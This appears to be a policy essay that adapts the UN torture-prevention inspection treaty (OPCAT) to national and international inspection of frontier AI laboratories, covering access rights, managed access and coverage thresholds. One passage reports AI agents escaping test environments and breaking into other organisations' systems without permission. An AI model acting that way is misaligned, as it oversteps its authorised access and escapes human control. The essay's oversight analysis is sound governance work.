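# Two-layer inspection of AI laboratories on the model of torture prevention visits

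## How torture prevention visits work, and who inspects AI laboratories now

The Optional Protocol to the UN Convention against Torture (OPCAT) is a treaty under which independent inspectors visit prisons, police cells and other places that people are not free to leave. The visits are meant to prevent torture and other ill-treatment. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in 2002, and it took effect in 2006. A state that joins agrees to admit two sets of inspectors. The first is a national preventive mechanism (NPM), an independent body or group of bodies that the state must maintain. The second is the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture (SPT), a group of 25 independent experts with its own right of entry.

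Frontier AI laboratories, the organisations that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, face no such visits. Several governments test models, mostly by agreement with the companies, and a few laws require companies to publish or report information. Applying OPCAT's two layers to AI is a design exercise, and nobody is about to implement it. No published proposal appears to apply OPCAT to AI laboratories in any detail, and the nearest one borrows from arms control. Any account of a national inspectorate (the AI counterpart of an NPM) or an international inspectorate (the counterpart of the Subcommittee) is therefore inference. The evidence from OPCAT is about places of detention, and how much of it applies to AI laboratories remains to be established.

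### From a banker's idea to a treaty

The idea came from Jean-Jacques Gautier, a Swiss banker and philanthropist who spent part of the 1970s researching ways to combat torture. He concluded that the International Committee of the Red Cross's visits to prisoners of war and political prisoners were very effective at preventing abuse, and he wanted similar regular visits to every place of detention in the world. Most of the following account of the negotiations comes from *Optional Protocol to the UN Convention against Torture* (2010), an implementation manual that the Association for the Prevention of Torture (APT) published with the Inter-American Institute of Human Rights (IIHR). Gautier founded the APT in 1977 under another name, so the account reflects the campaigners' view of their own campaign.

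When the UN began negotiating a convention against torture in 1978, Gautier's allies hoped to write the visits into it, but gave up because they expected many states to resist unrestricted inspection of their prisons. Niall MacDermot, who led the International Commission of Jurists, persuaded Gautier to put the visits in a separate optional protocol that states could join later. Costa Rica submitted a draft of the protocol in March 1980 and asked the UN to set it aside until the main convention was finished.

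That took years. Meanwhile, in 1987, the Council of Europe adopted its own convention, which created the European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT) to visit places of detention in its member states. The CPT is older than the UN's Subcommittee.

Costa Rica submitted a new text in 1991, which independent experts from 21 countries had revised. The government explained its reasoning in a memorandum attached to the UN Commission on Human Rights' *Letter dated 15 January 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Costa Rica* (1991). It argued that most international law against torture applies only after somebody has become a victim, whereas the new body would make visits before that happened. The body's members would look for facts and give advice, but would never rule on whether a state had broken the law.

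A drawback of this choice, according to the memorandum, is that visitors who cannot hear witnesses under judicial rules will sometimes find the facts too unclear to support a recommendation. They can then only suggest further investigation or another visit.

Costa Rica also explained why the UN's existing Committee against Torture, which examines states' compliance with the main convention, should not make the visits itself. One reason was the Committee's workload. Another was that a body that handles complaints against a government will struggle to win that government's trust and cooperation during visits. Costa Rica wrote in the memorandum that combining the two jobs "creates confusions and contradictions endangering and weakening both functions". The same argument could be made against placing an AI inspectorate inside a regulator that also issues fines.

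The 1991 draft had only an international layer. A UN working group opened in 1992, spent eight years trying to agree on an international visiting body, and reached a stalemate. In 2001 the Mexican delegation proposed also requiring every state to set up visiting bodies of its own. Reactions were mixed, but the proposal restarted the talks, and in 2002 the group's chair combined the two approaches in a compromise text. The working group never reached consensus on that text either, but the General Assembly adopted it on 18 December 2002 by 127 votes to 4, with 42 abstentions. The United States, Nigeria, the Marshall Islands and Palau voted against. The two-layer structure was thus introduced late in the talks to break a deadlock, and nobody had tested it as a whole before states signed up to it.

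OPCAT entered into force on 22 June 2006, after the twentieth ratification. The Subcommittee started work in February 2007 with ten members, and the fiftieth ratification triggered its expansion to 25.

### What the state and the two bodies owe one another

A preventive visit needs no complaint or suspicion, which is the main change from the parent convention. Under that convention, the Committee against Torture can visit a country only if it has well-founded indications of systematic torture and the government agrees. A government that ratifies OPCAT agrees in advance to all later visits.

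According to APT and IIHR, the visits work in several ways. The chance of an unannounced visit may deter abuse. Experts see conditions for themselves and talk to detainees in private, so their advice can be practical. They also look for risk factors and patterns of failure, such as poor training or weak supervision, and try to address them before anyone is abused. APT and IIHR say long experience has shown such visits to be extremely effective, but they are advocates, and the claim needs independent evidence.

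Article 1 of the *Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture* (2002) states the treaty's objective, which is to establish regular visits by both international and national bodies. Article 2 creates the international body, the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, and article 3 requires each state to have a national preventive mechanism (NPM). The remaining articles link the state, the NPM and the Subcommittee in what APT and IIHR call a triangular relationship, the first in an international human rights treaty.

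| From | To | What the treaty provides |
|---|---|---|
| State | NPM | Set it up within a year of joining (article 17); guarantee its independence and resources (18); open places of detention to it (20); examine its recommendations and discuss how to carry them out (22); publish its annual report (23) |
| State | Subcommittee | Receive it and open places of detention to it; supply information; help it stay in contact with the NPM; examine its recommendations and discuss how to carry them out (12) |
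| Subcommittee | State | Visit and make recommendations; advise on setting up the NPM (11); report in confidence (16) |
| Subcommittee | NPM | Keep in direct contact, confidentially if necessary; offer training and technical help (11) |
| NPM | State | Examine the treatment of detainees regularly; make recommendations; comment on laws and bills (19) |

The NPM has a right to contact the Subcommittee, send it information and meet with it, but has no duty to report to it.

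Both bodies make recommendations, which the state must examine and discuss with them. Neither can fine a prison governor, order a cell block to close or release a detainee. The *OPCAT Factsheet May 2026* (2026) from the UK NPM, a network of 21 organisations, lists seven state obligations. These include opening all places of detention to scrutiny, cooperating with both bodies and considering their recommendations, but there is no duty to follow those recommendations. If a state refuses to cooperate or to improve matters, the Subcommittee can ask its parent body, the Committee against Torture, to make a public statement or publish the confidential report, which is the strongest measure the treaty provides.

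Costa Rica chose this approach in 1991, betting that governments would open their prisons to advisers when they would not open them to judges. A similar arrangement might appeal to AI companies that fear handing evidence to a prosecutor, though this is a guess about their motives that cannot be established from OPCAT.

### Who oversees AI laboratories in December 2026

In the United States, most federal oversight depends on developers' consent. The government's testing centre is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST, the federal standards agency. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and until recently was called CAISI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates their systems for national security risks, chiefly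 in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that these agreements allow the government to examine models before and after public release. CAISSI also represents US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", a role that any international inspectorate would have to take into account.

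In August 2026 the White House also met with the AI companies to discuss a framework for government review of frontier models before launch. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that there was no plan to publish the details, so outsiders cannot easily tell what the companies have accepted.

More is public about the voluntary accord that President Trump and leading AI executives signed on 29 September. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who will assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended, and to try to keep their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In early December administration officials met six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX)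 and set dates. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, minimum internal standards are due and an independent committee of each company's board should have met to review compliance, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported. The audits provide some outside scrutiny, but each company hires its own auditor, while a prison inspected under OPCAT has no say in who visits it.

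California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risk, and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers have fifteen days to report a critical safety incident, or twenty-four hours if it poses an imminent threat to the public, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*.

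The state has real powers over a laboratory, but it exercises them through documents that the laboratory writes. Companies may also redact their published frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch", in contrast to a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

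*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends the approach of California's SB 53. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so under the law they design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain the means to check it. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. The report concedes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. SB 53 does not provide for a visiting team to enter laboratories, so its provisions for checking companies are weaker than those for disclosure.

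The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Under the AI Act of 2024, the European Commission, working through its AI Office, can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models through an interface or the source code, and require changes. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers date from August 2026. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models includes no express right to enter a laboratory unannounced.

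The UK AI Security Institute is a government research body that, according to NIST, does joint work with its American counterpart. It has tested models since 2023 but has no statutory power to make a company hand one over. Third-party evaluators, which are private or non-profit organisations such as METR that test models or review safety claims, depend even more on a laboratory's consent. The laboratory decides which model they see and for how long. SB 53 requires a developer's transparency report to describe the role any such evaluator played, but it does not require the developer to use one.

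Beyond these national and regional arrangements, no international body may enter an AI laboratory without an invitation. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, relies on states' reports to a conference of the parties and does not provide for visits to companies.

In autumn 2026, governments called for more oversight. Finland and Norway led *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed the call, which seeks mandatory testing and a "possible" international oversight body. Days later, Singapore's foreign minister told the UN that AI may need an international institution with some of the functions of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and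 suggested a UN framework convention, according to *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026).

Later steps have been more modest, and none gives international inspectors access to AI laboratories. In October, Singapore's prime minister proposed an international pilot for sharing lessons from AI incidents (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). In November, governments and companies pledged in Paris to test powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, *Finland’s AI Safety Push*, 2026).

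### The nearest existing proposal

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) ask what inspection a future AI treaty would need. They used a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties nearly always inspect each other, and inspectors come from an institution 4.9% of the time. In treaties among many states, that figure is 47.4%. The article gives two plausible reasons for the difference: hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and a government finds it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

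They propose a new organisation like the one that enforces the chemical weapons ban. It would rely mainly on continuous remote monitoring, using data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing. On-site inspections would be secondary. Some would be routine visits to the most important facilities, and others would follow an anomaly or a request from a state. Unusual computing activity could also trigger an inspection automatically, because states have been reluctant to accuse a violator with a powerful patron.

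The arms control plan supports the case for an international layer, but it is designed for verification inspections, which establish whether a party is keeping a specific rule. Preventive visitors under OPCAT come without an accusation and give advice. The plan also has no counterpart to the NPM, a permanent body inside each country that can return to the same site year after year, so the case for a national layer has to come from OPCAT's own record.

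### Where a laboratory is unlike a prison

APT and IIHR argue that because places of detention are closed, detainees' safety depends on the people in charge, and abuse can go unchallenged unless outsiders look in. This is the rationale for OPCAT. Frontier AI laboratories are also closed. The public cannot see internal deployment, in which a laboratory uses a model in its own work, sometimes before anyone outside knows the model exists. This similarity makes prisons and laboratories worth comparing, but the comparison fails in several respects.

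OPCAT binds states, and it covers private institutions only where a public authority has ordered, encouraged or tolerated the custody. The Subcommittee addresses its recommendations to a government that controls the prison or the law under which the prison operates.

An AI laboratory is usually a company pursuing its own business. A state that joined an AI version of OPCAT would therefore be consenting to inspections of premises it does not run, and would need domestic law to bind the owner to that consent. International inspectors already visit private chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues chose that regime as their institutional model partly because of how it deals with industry. But the company would be a fourth party in OPCAT's three-way arrangement. Some recommendations would be for the government and others for the company, which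 would need its own duty to respond.

A prisoner is in one cell at a time, but a laboratory can keep copies of a model's weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, in several data centres, some rented and some abroad. Inspectors might search a headquarters thoroughly and still miss the model that mattered. They might also increase the risk of theft, since whoever copies the weights has the model, and each new person with access is another way for it to be stolen. Remote monitoring would help with the first problem, but OPCAT is built around visits and offers little experience of it.

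Prison visits also differ in that the people the treaty protects can tell a visitor in private what has happened to them, while the best-informed people in a laboratory are employees whose careers depend on the company. SB 53 already requires confidential channels for staff to raise safety concerns and protects them against retaliation, so an inspectorate in California could build on those protections.

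The hardest difference to overcome is that AI has no equivalent of the absolute ban on torture. That ban binds every state, including those that have signed no human rights treaty, and applies even during wars and emergencies, so a visiting expert never has to persuade a government that torture is wrong.

There is no comparable agreement about what an AI laboratory must never do. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, CAISSI covers threats to national security, and the White House accord largely covers systems that stray from their designers' intentions. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe a related problem that even arms control inspectors face. Sarin has no civilian use, but the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so an inspector has to judge whether a capability is dangerous. They also estimate that AI capabilities are superseded every 6 to 24 months, while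 the chemical weapons procedures of 1997 still largely hold. Inspectors would therefore have to keep revising what they count as dangerous.

The 1991 design reduces this problem. OPCAT's visitors do not rule on violations, so they can recommend better supervision in a police station without first deciding whether anyone there has committed torture. AI inspectors could likewise point out weak security or a missing safety test before governments had agreed on a full list of prohibited conduct. Their advice would carry less weight, though, because the Subcommittee advises governments on how to keep an obligation that already binds them, while statutes cover only a few of the matters on which AI inspectors would advise. On the rest, a laboratory would have made at most a voluntary pledge.

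## Defining the places, records and people inspectors may reach

OPCAT sets out inspectors' rights of access, so no team has to negotiate them before a visit, and article 30 does not allow reservations. Article 4 defines the places inspectors may visit. Articles 14 and 20 list what the Subcommittee and the NPM may see and whom they may question, and articles 15 and 21 protect the people who talk to them. An AI treaty would need a carefully worded counterpart to each. *Detained or Not Detained*, a commentary on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, reports that many states have read article 4 narrowly to keep inspectors out of some facilities.

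### What counts as a place of detention

Article 4 of the *Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture* defines a place of detention as any public or private setting that a person may not leave at will, if a public authority ordered, encouraged, consented to or acquiesced in the confinement. The place must be under the state's "jurisdiction and control". The article lists no types of building. It also covers places where the state may hold people in future, so inspectors can visit an empty cell.

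In practice, some inspectors have had less access than this. A few national laws let the NPM visit only where a court or administrative body has ordered the detention, which excludes places where the state merely tolerates it. Some states have given their own NPM less access than they give the Subcommittee, although they owe both the same. The Subcommittee responded in June 2024 with its first general comment, a formal statement of how it reads the treaty. It had received more than 70 written submissions, according to Scoop's *UN Torture Prevention Body Announces Visits For 2025 And Adopts General Comment* (2024).

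The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture's *General comment No. 1 (2024) on article 4 of the Optional Protocol* takes the broad view on every disputed point. People count as detained if they cannot leave in practice, even if they are free to go on paper and whatever national law calls the building. The comment's examples include nursing homes, quarantine hotels, religious boarding schools, aeroplanes and shopping malls where private guards hold a suspect, and the Subcommittee deliberately left the list open. A state that hands a facility to a contractor remains responsible for it and must ensure that inspectors can enter.

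The English text of article 4 covers places under a state's jurisdiction *and* control, while the French text has *or*, and all six language versions have equal authority. In the dispute over which wording to follow, the Subcommittee chose *or*, because requiring both would leave places that no inspector could visit.

This reading matters most when detention crosses a border. If one state leases a prison in another and both belong to OPCAT, both NPMs should be able to visit and make recommendations to both governments. The older European Committee (CPT) similarly visited Tilburg prison in the Netherlands in 2011 and reported to the Belgian and Dutch governments. The Subcommittee accepts that inspectors may be unable to enter a place that a non-member state controls. The member state must then do everything in its power to arrange access, for example through a bilateral agreement, and it may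 not move detainees abroad to avoid visits.

The comment also leaves it to the inspectors to decide whether a place falls within their mandate. Otherwise a government could keep them out simply by denying that it was holding anyone there.

A general comment does not bind states as the treaty does, and here the Subcommittee was interpreting the limits of its own powers. Its case for the broad reading rests heavily on the absolute ban on torture, and AI inspectors would have no equivalent ban to cite. The drafters of an AI treaty would therefore do better to include in the original text the phrase "jurisdiction or control", coverage of private and rented premises, and a right for inspectors to decide what is in scope. OPCAT had been in force for 18 years before the Subcommittee set out these points.

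### What inspectors may see, and whom they may ask

Articles 14 and 20 give the two bodies almost the same rights. They may learn how many people the state is holding, in how many places, and where. They may see all information about the treatment of detainees and enter every part of a facility. They may interview detainees without witnesses, along with anyone else they believe has relevant information. They also choose the places and the people themselves, so the host cannot limit a visit to what it wants to show. Without the right to a full list of places, inspectors would struggle to notice a site that the state had not mentioned.

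Article 14 allows a state to object to a visit by the Subcommittee, but article 20 has no such clause for the NPM. The text therefore gives the national body the stronger right of entry.

Even against the Subcommittee, a state can object only to a visit to a particular place, and only when urgent and compelling grounds of national defence, public safety, natural disaster or serious disorder there temporarily prevent the visit. A declared state of emergency is not enough by itself. A riot could delay a visit to one prison, but it would not justify refusing visits to others. Under article 13, the state may also oppose a named outside expert chosen to accompany the Subcommittee, which then proposes someone else. The treaty provides no such veto over the Subcommittee's own members.

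Articles 15 and 21 forbid any authority or official to order, apply, permit or tolerate a sanction against someone for giving the inspectors information, "whether true or false". If the protection covered only true statements, prison officials could claim that a statement was false and use the inquiry to find out who had made it. Some false accusations will go unpunished as a result, but this is easier to accept when the inspectors punish nobody and can check one account against another. Under Article 21, confidential information that the NPM collects is also privileged, and neither inspection body may publish personal data without the person's express consent.

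These protections would need to be extended for AI laboratories. The main duty in articles 15 and 21 falls on an "authority or official", but an engineer at a private laboratory has more to fear from an employer. National law would have to forbid laboratories from dismissing engineers, taking away their shares or suing them under confidentiality agreements because they spoke to inspectors, at least if they spoke to no one else.

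### The same rights in an AI laboratory

Secrecy is a more serious obstacle in a laboratory than in a prison. Managed access, a method from weapons inspection, lets inspectors check what they need while shielding unrelated secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the method for challenge inspections, which one member state can request against another. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to testing for the presence of listed substances. Instead of opening every building, it may ask the inspectors to choose a certain number to enter. A host that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern another way.

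Nuclear inspection has a comparable rule in the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the International Atomic Energy Agency wider access. A state may shield commercial secrets and information that could help others build weapons, but the agency must still be able to give credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material.

Inspectors under both regimes have a narrower question to answer than preventive visitors do. An inspector looking for sarin can accept a machine that shows only whether sarin is present. Someone looking for weak supervision or a skipped safety test does not know in advance which document will matter, so neither the inspector nor the laboratory can be certain which secrets are irrelevant. The chemical rules are also less tested than they look, since no state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years. Managed access for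 AI would probably have to be selective, with inspectors free to read policies, incident logs and meeting records but required to state a specific question before examining source code, weights or hazardous test results.

The table applies OPCAT's clauses to a laboratory on that basis. Everything outside its first column is a design inference.

| OPCAT clause | Counterpart in a laboratory | Reason for access | Risk | Managed-access answer |
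|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and locations: 14(1)(a), 20(a) | Register of covered models, the sites that hold copies, and the chips at each | Reveals sites the laboratory has left out | A target list for thieves and foreign spies | National inspectorate keeps the register; international inspectors read it there |
| Premises: 14(1)(c), 20(c) | Offices and data centres, owned or rented | Shows who can reach the weights and whether security works | Theft, sabotage, exposure of other tenants' work | Escorts, no personal devices, covers over unrelated equipment, halls chosen by inspectors |
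| Information on treatment: 14(1)(b), 20(b) | Training and internal deployment records | Shows how the laboratory uses models that the public cannot see | Trade secrets, personal data in logs | Inspectors read originals on site and take away only agreed notes |
| Information on conditions: 14(1)(b), 20(b) | Safety test results, including failed and abandoned tests | Public summaries may omit bad results | Details that would help someone build a weapon or break into a system | Cleared specialists read the details; the report gives method and outcome |
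| No direct equivalent | Tests on the model, including versions without public safeguards | Checks the laboratory's own results | Theft of weights; a developer that sees the tests can train for them | Weights stay on the laboratory's machines; inspectors keep their test questions secret |
| Private interviews: 14(1)(d), 20(d) | Staff, contractors, former staff and directors | Reaches what nobody wrote down | Leaks; exposure of those who talk | No manager or company lawyer present; enough interviews that no one stands out |
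| Free choice: 14(1)(e), 20(e) | Inspectors pick the site, model, record and person | Prevents a staged tour | Disruption, fishing for secrets | Host may offer an alternative; inspectors decide whether it answers the question |
| Informants: 15, 21 | Protection from employers as well as officials | Staff will otherwise stay silent | False reports, secrets sent to the wrong people | Protection covers disclosures to inspectors through a secure channel |

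Testing the model has no counterpart in OPCAT and carries the greatest risk. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a partial solution: a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's sensitive data hidden from the other. Inspectors would load their test, and the laboratory would load its model. The same hardware could help confirm that the laboratory has loaded the model it actually uses and not a safer version. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand a well-resourced government trying to break in, and that the science of testing models is at an early stage.

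Walking through a building and talking to staff takes much less preparation. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors with a right of entry could start counting chips and installing cameras at once, and that physical access can often substitute for technology that nobody has built yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. It rates staff interviews and whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and well precedented, while most of the methods that use chips or sensors still need research. How well interviews and whistleblower programmes work is uncertain, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Still, OPCAT's access rights correspond to the methods that an AI inspectorate could use soonest.

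### What the EU can already demand

The European Union has gone further than most in writing access to models into law. Articles 91, 92 and 93 of the AI Act allow the AI Office to demand documents, evaluate models and require changes. Under article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from its panel of independent scientific experts. At the extreme, article 93 allows it to have a model withdrawn from the EU market. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as a planned escalation, with room for a "structured dialogue" with the company along the way.

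The EU's rules on access to the model are much more detailed than any OPCAT clause. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lists customer interfaces, the laboratory's internal access, source code, weights, hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, and more.

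It may also require the company to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This keeps the company from learning the tests but also removes a record that could expose an evaluator who was stealing the model. An AI inspectorate might instead keep the logging on and send the logs to a separate custodian, who would open them only if someone suspected theft.

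The regulation protects secrets mainly by controlling who sees them. Outside experts must follow security protocols, and before appointing them the Commission considers any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. A developer can submit reasoned objections to an expert, much as a state can under article 13 of OPCAT, but the developer's objections must concern the legal criteria for experts, and the Commission decides whether to act on them. If the case leads to proceedings, the Commission can let only named outside lawyers and technical experts who do not work for the company see confidential documents.

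In other respects the AI Office has less access than a prison visitor. It has no express right to enter a company's premises or interview its staff. EU lawmakers could have followed the precedent of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which lets the Commission inspect premises. The AI Office must also adopt a decision specifying the means of access and the deadline, whereas an OPCAT team can decide during a visit to ask to see a different room.

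Informants are also less secure than under OPCAT. The AI Office has opened a reporting tool for people who work with AI providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. But the EU's general whistleblower law protects people only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true. An employee who misunderstood a log file may have to defend that belief in court. OPCAT removes this burden because it protects informants whether their information is "true or false".

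The AI Office has sanctions that OPCAT's bodies lack. It can fine a company just for refusing a request for information, and its powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Office therefore both advises and punishes, a mixture Costa Rica rejected in 1991. Combining the two probably makes companies deliver documents faster and discuss them more guardedly.

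So far the AI Office has relied on written information. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal compliance talks as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked developers how they protect their models, allow independent testing and monitor models after release, according to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

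More pointed requests followed. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had entered the systems of three other organisations without permission. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office sent its requests after judging that the documents the two companies had volunteered were not enough. Public accounts up to early December describe requests for information, but none reports that the Office has used article 92 to examine a model directly.

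The incidents also exposed a dispute about the Act's scope. The models broke out during testing, and Constantin reports that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption puts testing beyond the AI Office's reach. The Commission told Soares that developers' duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market, and that how it applies before then is unsettled. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin said a company could escape more simply by saying that it has shut down the model in question and is now using another.

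### Coverage that follows the model

An AI treaty could avoid that dispute by stating when coverage begins and ends. It could cover a model and every version derived from it, from the start of the model's large training run until the developer has deleted the last copy. Inspectors could then enter any place where somebody trains, stores, tests or runs the model, and question anyone who works on it. A company that replaced one version with a successor would remain in scope if the successor was derived from the same model or met the threshold itself.

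The Subcommittee's approach to leased prisons fits this arrangement well. If a laboratory has its headquarters in one member state and rents a data centre in another, the host state has jurisdiction over the building, and the home state can regulate the company that controls the model. Both national inspectorates would have a right to visit, and each could send recommendations to both governments. If the data centre were in a state outside the treaty, the home state could forbid its laboratories to rent space there unless the contract admitted inspectors. Such a contract would be the commercial equivalent of the bilateral agreements the Subcommittee recommends.

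Inspectors could not keep track of every model that is published openly or trained in secret. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy, so the useful visits would come before release. To detect secret training, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for hidden buildings, because developers can increasingly spread one training run across many data centres and only a few companies make the chips. Preventive visitors are better suited to examining work that a laboratory admits to doing, so they would need a separate monitoring system to track the chips.

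Somebody must also decide which models are important enough to cover. The usual measure is compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU applies extra duties to models above 10²⁵ operations, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* reports, and California's SB 53 starts at 10²⁶. A cluster of 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, does 2 × 10¹⁸ a second in total and would reach the EU threshold in roughly 58 days. Scher and Thiergart describe 5,000 chips as a small-to-medium amount, so the EU threshold covers far more than the very largest projects. Reaching California's threshold in the same time would take ten times as many chips.

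Compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins and inspectors can check it against chips and electricity. But it is only a proxy for danger. Better methods allow a later model to do the same things with less compute, and a laboratory can improve a finished model by training it further or giving it more time to work on each problem.

A threshold can instead be based on the developer, as in SB 53, which reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a rule is easy to apply and would suit an inspectorate that examines how a company is managed, since weak security or a frightened safety team affects all the company's models. But it would not cover a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet.

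Capability is the criterion closest to what inspectors care about. A model that can plan a serious cyberattack justifies a visit however little compute went into it. But nobody knows a model's capabilities until it has been built and tested, and by then staff may have been using it internally for weeks. The developer also usually runs the first tests, and has an interest in a low score if a high one brings inspectors.

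The measures are more useful together. Developers could have to register any model above a compute threshold before training it, and inspectors could add smaller models based on evidence of what they can do. Once a company had one covered model, inspectors could examine the company's management and security as a whole. EU law already allows some flexibility of this kind, since the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on grounds other than compute, including its parameter count, dataset size and number of registered users, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

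The Subcommittee's rule that inspectors decide what is in scope would be harder to copy. A visitor can usually tell by looking whether someone can leave a room, but whether a small model is dangerous is a technical judgement on which competent people will disagree. A company should therefore probably be able to challenge that judgement in court. The inspectors could keep their access while the court considered the case, so that companies couldn't use litigation to delay visits.

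### A laboratory that refuses because of defence work

Suppose a national inspectorate arrives at a laboratory and asks to see a locked floor. The security officer refuses because the team there is adapting the laboratory's newest model for the defence ministry and the work is classified.

On OPCAT's model, the security officer could not refuse entry, because only the state can object to a visit. The company would have to admit the inspectors or ask the ministry to object formally. Article 14(2) permits objections on grounds of national defence, but only for an urgent and temporary obstacle to visiting a particular place. The ministry might reasonably ask for a few days' delay during a live military operation, but classification lasts for years, so an objection based on it alone would amount to a permanent exemption. Article 14(2) applies only to the Subcommittee, so a national inspectorate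 modelled on an NPM would not face that objection.

Britain's military detention sites show how such an exemption can arise without an outright refusal. HM Inspectorate of Prisons visited them every two to three years, including the cells where the armed forces hold personnel under arrest, but only with the military's agreement and at its invitation. The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, in a report on the United Kingdom, judged this incompatible with OPCAT's purpose and called for a right to make unannounced visits to all places of detention. It also found that no member of the UK's NPM had explicit powers to visit detention facilities that British forces had set up abroad. An inspector who depends on an invitation can lose it after an unwelcome report, and most outside testing of AI models today has the same weakness.

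The comparison supports a right to enter the locked floor, but it does not show that inspectors should see everything there. A visitor can examine a military cell and speak to the person in it without learning much about military operations. But on the laboratory's floor, the secrets being protected may include the model itself and the data used to adapt it.

This visit would therefore rely more on managed access than most. The inspectorate could send two members with security clearance, and the ministry could object to a named person but not to the visit. These two would ask which model the team had started from, who could copy its weights, whether the adapted version had been through the laboratory's safety tests, and who could shut it down. They would not ask about the military task, and staff could cover screens showing targets or intelligence. The international inspectorate would receive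 only the answers. The ordinary team would inspect the original model elsewhere in the building, because a defence contract for one copy would not take the others out of scope.

The inspectors would also need to make sure that the classified floor was not hiding civilian work. They could compare the computing power assigned to the floor with the laboratory's total, and ask a cleared official from outside the project to confirm how the team was using that power.

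Governments may not accept even this much. The AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and states that insisted on this exclusion in their own regional law would probably want one in a treaty. The drafters could then at least limit the exclusion to the military adaptation and keep the underlying model covered. If the ministry still kept the floor closed, the inspectors should record the refusal in their report and state that they can give no assurance about the work there. They should not treat the refusal as a sign of a violation, as can happen in nuclear non-proliferation according to Baker and colleagues, because a preventive body is not there to find violations.

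## Setting up an independent national inspection body

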